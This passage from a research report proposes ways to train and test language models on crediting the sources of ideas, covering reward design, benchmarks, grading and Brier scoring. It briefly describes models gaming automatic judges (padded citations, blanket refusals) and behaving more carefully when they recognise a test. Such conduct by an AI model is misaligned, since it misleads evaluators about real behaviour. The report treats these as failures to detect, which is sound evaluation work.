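| Method | Evidence about attribution | Likely failure | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and questions in pretraining | Improves citation of training documents in small models | Citing a document with a suitable title | The document is on the right subject but lacks the claim |
| Training to quote | Makes wording easier to trace, but doesn't name sources | Copying without credit, or stringing together stock phrases | More matches, but mostly short ones without quotation marks |
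| Rewards for supported citations | Concern support for claims, not credit for ideas | Padded bibliographies, and citing whatever search returns | Removing a reference leaves every claim equally well supported |
| Reward for finding the paper an author cited | Improves source-finding in computer science | Favouring famous papers | Wrong choices have far more citations than the right ones |
| Penalty for wrong names | Little direct evidence | Declining everything | The model won't connect the veil of ignorance with Rawls |
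| Correctness with calibration | Shown for facts and mathematics only | Naming someone every time, with low confidence | Many names at 10% confidence and almost no "I don't know" |
| "RELIED ON" training | Improves reports about supplied information | Writing "none" for unfamiliar kinds of source | Removing a source changes the answer, but the model didn't credit it |
| Examples and principles for wording | Not tested for ideas from training | Disclaimers on everything | The advice about bread comes with a note on its origin |

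Any training method that uses an automatic judge can teach a model to score higher without citing sources more accurately. For example, a judge may accept a citation because the claim repeats words from the source, even if the source contradicts it. This problem shows when the judge's scores keep rising but people who open the sources find no improvement.

### A proposed training mix

What follows is a proposal. Nobody has tested the combination, and the percentages are guesses to start from.

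1. In pretraining, add the title, author and date after documents with reliable public records, such as open-access papers and code repositories. Write questions and answers for a selected part of them, including some that ask who had an idea and which text came first. Leave out private documents, because labels could make it easier to extract their contents.
2. In fine-tuning, make about half of the examples ordinary requests that need no note on origin. Use about 20% for sources that the model finds and opens, 15% for real searches that find nothing, and 15% for questions from memory, where the right reply is a tentative name or "I don't know". Include letters, speeches and code as well as research.
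3. In reinforcement learning, reward names from memory with c − (q − c)² − t², and give zero for "I don't know". For citations found by searching, give points only when the cited passage supports the claim, with nothing extra for format or number. Subtract a little for each reference that adds no support and for each note on origin that the user doesn't need.
4. Have people open a random sample of the cited sources throughout training, and use a second judge that never affects the reward. If its scores and the main judge's move apart, stop and correct the reward.

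A developer with a small budget should begin with the second and third steps. Choi and colleagues got their improvement from 350 passages, whereas labelling has to happen while the model is learning the documents. Searching can also find prior work that the model never saw in training, which labelling cannot help it name. The developer should leave out training to quote until the chatbot has a tool that adds the quotation marks and the link.

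## Testing how well a model attributes

A developer who tries this training mix needs to test whether it worked. Like the training, the test needs ideas whose history is already known, so it can't use the Sunday argument. Some of the ideas should need no credit, or a model that names a source for everything would look ideal. Nobody has yet run the whole test described here, but researchers have tried most of its parts.

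### Four kinds of idea

*Ideas with one known source* are the easiest to collect. When Choi and colleagues checked 100 of their passages with hidden citations, they had to correct the identity of the cited work in ten and discard one. After they fixed their software, 99 of another 100 passed.

A passage that cites a paper often shares its vocabulary, which makes the source easier to find. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrote each of 100 new papers as a research proposal in four ways. The mildest version changed only the voice, and the most thorough rebuilt the paper from a different theoretical starting point. They allowed at most 2% of a proposal's six-word sequences to appear in the paper. A specialist should still look for earlier origins, since the paper cited in a passage may be a famous retelling of the idea.

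*Common knowledge* includes why bread goes stale in the fridge. A tester could count an idea as common knowledge if several textbooks state it without a citation and three people in the field agree that nobody would expect one.

Several people sometimes arrive at the same idea independently, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. The answer key should list every known originator, and graders should accept any of them but mark a reply wrong if it says that Darwin alone had the idea.

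*Newly constructed ideas* have no earlier source to name. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) used three sets of them. The first consisted of research questions that papers had answered, with one or two core parts changed, such as the method or the outcome. Ideas in the second set each contained an invented name that returned no search results. The third set came from papers accepted at a 2026 conference, which had appeared after the models were trained.

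Strange details make it more likely that an idea is new, but they also make the test easier. Zyskind combined real terms into questions that nobody had studied. The answers implied that somebody had studied them in 1% of cases for nonsensical combinations, 7% for far-fetched ones and 19% for plausible ones. A test made only of absurd ideas would therefore underestimate how often models credit new ideas to earlier work.

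A tester can also discard any supposedly new idea that a model produces from a general prompt on the same subject. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) uses a similar comparison to estimate how much a writer added beyond what a model would have written from the task description alone. The tester's check only screens out obvious ideas, because an idea can be old even if the model doesn't produce it from a general prompt.

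Many new ideas are only partly new. Suppose the tester invents an island whose only ferry runs on Sundays, and argues that closing the mainland library on Sundays would shut the islanders out. This new example relies on an existing principle, that services should open when people can reach them. Liu and colleagues built 100 such hybrids by adding one earlier paper's contribution to a new proposal. A model should credit the earlier paper for that contribution without attributing or rejecting the rest. CoI-Agent, an existing program with a novelty check, named the earlier paper for only 11 of the hybrids, and it rejected all 11 outright.

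### Four versions of each question

The tester should present each idea with and without search, and with and without a request for sources, in a new conversation each time. With 100 ideas of each kind, this takes 1,600 conversations, or 4,800 if each runs three times. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) made about 16,000 calls to the systems it tested and collected 33,000 grading votes for under $900. Long searches by research agents would cost more.

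The request for attribution can be as simple as "Who made this argument?" In the version without that request, the user should set a task in which the idea would need credit, such as drafting a paragraph for a magazine essay, and the prompt should not mention citations. If the model has to come up with the idea itself, a grader should check that the idea appears in the reply before grading the attribution.

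Which model scores higher on attribution can depend on whether the question asks for the author. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models quotations and asked either who wrote them or in what context they were written. On one set of quotations, GPT-5.1 named the right author more often than Kimi-K2.5 when asked directly (26.7% against 22.5%), but less often when asked about the context (13.0% against 16.4%). The instructions limited every answer to one sentence, which may have led models to leave out names they could have given.

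When the test allows search, a frozen copy of the web lets testers repeat a run with the same material, but the live web is closer to what users have. *OpenFrontiers* used both when it tested whether agents could prove recently solved mathematical problems. On the live web, 167 of the 181 successes came from attempts that had fetched a source for the published solution. Fetching the solution defeats the purpose of a rediscovery test, but in an attribution test the model should look for it and credit whoever published it.

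Another useful version of the test puts the earlier work in the conversation. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals after giving them an excerpt from the paper that introduced the proposal's central method. The models acknowledged that the paper was relevant in 137 of 175 usable proposals but correctly credited it with the method in only 61. In 71 proposals, they claimed some further detail as their contribution, and 37 of those details were in the same paper.

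### Keeping the answers out of training data

The test questions and answers should stay out of the training data, but the sources should often be in it, because a model can't name a paper from memory if it never learned about the paper. The tester also needs some sources that appeared after training ended. When an idea comes from one of these, a model without search should say it doesn't know the source, and a model with search should find it.

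In a similar check, do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial systems that answer questions from a supplied set of documents. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the 1,000 questions, so the systems should have declined to answer those. The system based on Google's Gemini answered them in 53 of 54 trials. It also had the highest accuracy of the three, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

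A model may already be familiar with an item published after its training ended. AI systems solved many of the problems in *OpenFrontiers*, and a later model from the same company might have learned from that work. The benchmark therefore excludes problems solved by earlier systems from the tested model's company, which left only 15 of 40 problems for the OpenAI models.

A predictor trained on models' outputs could also use the models' familiarity with an idea as a clue to its novelty rating. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduced RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas with experts' judgements of their novelty. In a sample of these, Zyskind found signs that models were already familiar with 72% of the ideas rated most novel but only 33% of those rated least novel.

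Testers should keep at least half of the questions unpublished and use accounts whose terms bar the company from training on the questions. They also need new questions regularly. Liu and colleagues note that testing models with newer training data will require rebuilding their collection from later papers.

### Grading the replies

A program can check whether a reference exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for copies of cited pages whose addresses were dead. Across ten models and agents, 3% to 13% of the cited addresses were dead and had no archived copy. Most of these pages presumably never existed, but the archive is incomplete, so a few may have been real.

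Programs that check references also need testing. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR used one on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms. *HALLMARK* offers 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error for testing such programs. A program can also confirm that a quoted passage appears in the cited paper, as *ResearchQA* (2026) does, but a person or a language model must judge whether the passage contains the idea.

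Model graders should come from several companies and not know whose reply they are reading. Do Rosario and colleagues used three, which all agreed on 98.9% of short factual answers. Judging what a reply implies about an idea's origin is harder. Zyskind's two graders agreed on 87% of ordinary answers when they classified each question as studied, open or somewhere in between. Agreement doesn't show that the models are right, so experts should grade a random sample and every case where they disagree. For reworded ideas, the tester can ask the source's author, as Gupta and Pruthi did, but someone with no stake in the credit should make the final decision.

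A test should grade each idea separately. Du and colleagues also had an automatic score that added up the exaggerated claims in a proposal. The score agreed with human readers in 91 of 175 cases, little better than chance, on whether a proposal had dropped its claim to the borrowed method. A proposal could drop that claim and make another unfounded one, which left the total unchanged.

### What to measure

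| Measure | What the grader counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attribution | Right sources, including any originator on the list | Ideas that have a known source |
| Fabricated citations | References to works that don't exist | All references given |
| Unsupported citations | Real works that don't contain the idea | References to real works |
| False claims of originality | Replies that say or imply, without grounds, that an idea is new or the model's own | All replies that state a test idea |
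| Needless credit | Sources or notes on origin for common knowledge, and earlier work credited with a new idea | Common-knowledge and new ideas |
| Calibration | The gap between stated confidence and correctness | Names given with a confidence |

For ideas with a known source, the tester should also count separately how often the model names the wrong source, says "I don't know", or doesn't mention a source at all. The last count matters most when nobody has asked for a source.

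Needless credit has received little study. The closest evidence comes from Zyskind's 40 questions, which were drawn from newly accepted papers. Asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of them unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. More often, it described the question as mostly answered in related papers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge better but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers. Zyskind's categories group answers that exaggerate earlier work with answers that leave the matter unclear, so a model that reports only where it searched could lose marks. An attribution test that uses these categories should instead count "I found nothing in these places" as a good reply.

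The usual measure of calibration is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

N is the number of names. For each name, qᵢ is the stated confidence and cᵢ is 1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong, as in the reward that Damani and colleagues used. A name given with 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

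A model's Brier score also improves when it gives higher probabilities to correct names than to wrong ones. Suppose two models each name 100 sources and get 60 right. One states 60% confidence every time and scores 0.24. The other states 90% for 50 names, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better score of 0.15.

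A model could improve its score by naming only the easiest sources. To prevent this, the tester should ask the model, in a separate conversation, for its best guess at the source of every sourced idea and its confidence in each guess. These guesses can't replace the ordinary replies, because the two can differ greatly, as Astra's results show.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Some of the most direct tests check whether a model names the right source. *CiteGuard* (2025) uses CiteME, a collection of 130 excerpts that are each missing one citation. A larger test by Choi and colleagues also separates failures to find the right paper from failures to choose it once found, so a developer can see which step to improve. If the search finds the right paper 80% of the time and the model then chooses it 75% of the time, the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. But the test gives no credit for saying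 "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four widely used general benchmarks with the same fault.

Some factual tests penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 questions on 42 topics without search and told them to answer only if they were confident. Its index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for declining. This scoring could be applied to "Whose idea is this?" with little change, but the test's questions are about facts such as the heating value of coke.

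| Test | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Correct attribution with search | Credit for declining, needless credit, calibration |
| Berman and colleagues | Right, wrong and missing authors of quotations, with and without a request | Reworded ideas, fabricated citations, calibration |
| Jackson and colleagues | Wrong answers weighed against declining | Whose idea something is |
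| Rao and colleagues | Fabricated web addresses | Whether a real page supports the claim |
| *ResearchQA* | Whether a cited passage is in the paper | Whether the paper deserves the credit |
| *Is this Idea Novel?* | Judgements of novelty | Whether a model credits earlier work |
| Zyskind | Needless credit for new research questions, and exaggerated claims about papers | Common knowledge, and ideas outside research |
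| Du and colleagues | False claims of originality in research proposals, with and without the source supplied | Ideas outside research, and calibration |
| *OpenFrontiers* | Whether a model can prove a known result | Whether it credits the person who proved it |

First Proof's expert referees come closest to judging credit as a whole, but each batch has only ten math problems. None of these tests covers all four kinds of idea or includes a Brier score for naming sources.

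### Two models on 100 ideas

Suppose two models each receive 100 ideas with known sources. Model A names a source for 90 of them and gets 60 right. Model B names a source for only 50 and gets 45 right. It labels another 45 "unknown" and presents the remaining five as its own.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right source | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong source | 30 | 5 |
| "Unknown" | 10 | 45 |
| Presented as its own | 0 | 5 |
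| Share of named sources that are right | 67% | 90% |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 30 | 35 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −30 | 15 |

The penalty applies to each wrong source and each false claim of originality. With a penalty of three points, which suits a confidence threshold of 75%, A scores 60 − 3 × 30 = −30 and B scores 45 − 3 × (5 + 5) = 15. A scores higher than B only if the penalty is below 0.75, which means treating a mistake as less important than a correct credit.

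The same kind of reversal happens with real models. In results that Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus 36%, but Claude ranked first on their index. When GPT-5 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining or giving a partial answer.

A model that answered "unknown" 100 times would score zero and beat A, although it would never credit anyone. Jackson and colleagues calculate that a model that always declined to answer would have come fourth of 36 on their index. The number of sources a model names correctly should therefore appear beside its score.

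A hundred ideas are also too few to measure the difference well. If the results are independent between models and across ideas, sampling error alone gives B's 45-point lead a range of roughly 3 to 87 points.

### Who should set the penalty

The company that made the model shouldn't set the penalty, and nobody should set it after seeing the results. For research writing, a panel of editors, readers and working researchers could set it. Some of the researchers should be little known, because a wrong name can give their credit to someone famous. For a general chatbot, users should have more say, since they put up with both the mistakes and the refusals to guess.

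The panel may want a larger penalty for false claims of originality than for wrong sources, because a reader can check a wrong source but has nothing to look up when a model falsely claims an idea as its own. In the example, A would match B's score only if each of B's five false claims lost 12 points while wrong sources still lost three. The panel might also deduct points for "unknown", because that answer leaves an author without credit. If each "unknown" lost one point, A would score −40 and B −30.

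Publishing the scores at several penalties lets readers use the penalty they think is right. CustomGPT.ai, which employs do Rosario and colleagues, sells one of the systems they compared. They used a penalty of four points but also tried settings from one to nine. OpenAI's system came first at every setting, so the choice of penalty didn't put their own product ahead.

The panel must also decide whether to tell models the penalty. Stating it tests whether a model can follow a rule about risk. Leaving it out, as Do Rosario and colleagues did, tests how the product behaves for users, who seldom specify a penalty.

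### How a good score can mislead

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Invented names, identical wording and bare questions such as "Who made this argument?" all make a test easier to recognise. If the model takes more care over sources when it recognises a test, its score will be too high. Testers can place the same ideas in ordinary requests, with the typing errors and irrelevant details that real users include, and compare the results. They can also grade a sample of real conversations from consenting users. If the model credits far more sources in the test than in similar real conversations, the test score is a poor guide to how it attributes ideas in normal use.

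The choice of items can also make a test misleading. About 87% of Choi and colleagues' full collection comes from two conferences, CVPR and NeurIPS, although their main test draws equally from five. Zyskind's questions are mostly about machine learning. Berman and colleagues found that models name famous authors more reliably than obscure ones. When asked about a quotation's context, models also left out the names of Black women more often than those of white men of similar fame, by 15 percentage points on average. A test should therefore report results separately by the author's fame and background, and include blog posts, speeches and letters to newspapers.

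The test also needs code items of all four kinds, for example an unusual function from one repository, a standard sorting routine, an algorithm that two programmers published independently, and a function written for the test. A model that attributes ideas from papers well may still leave out the author of a function, because programmers and researchers give credit differently.

An average over the four kinds of idea would also hide how a model behaves in everyday use. Suppose that 95 of every 100 ideas in a chatbot's replies are common knowledge and five have a source worth naming. A model that credits a source needlessly for 10% of the common knowledge would add nine or ten needless credits for every five useful ones, even if it named all five sources correctly. The same model could score very well on a test with equal numbers of each kind.
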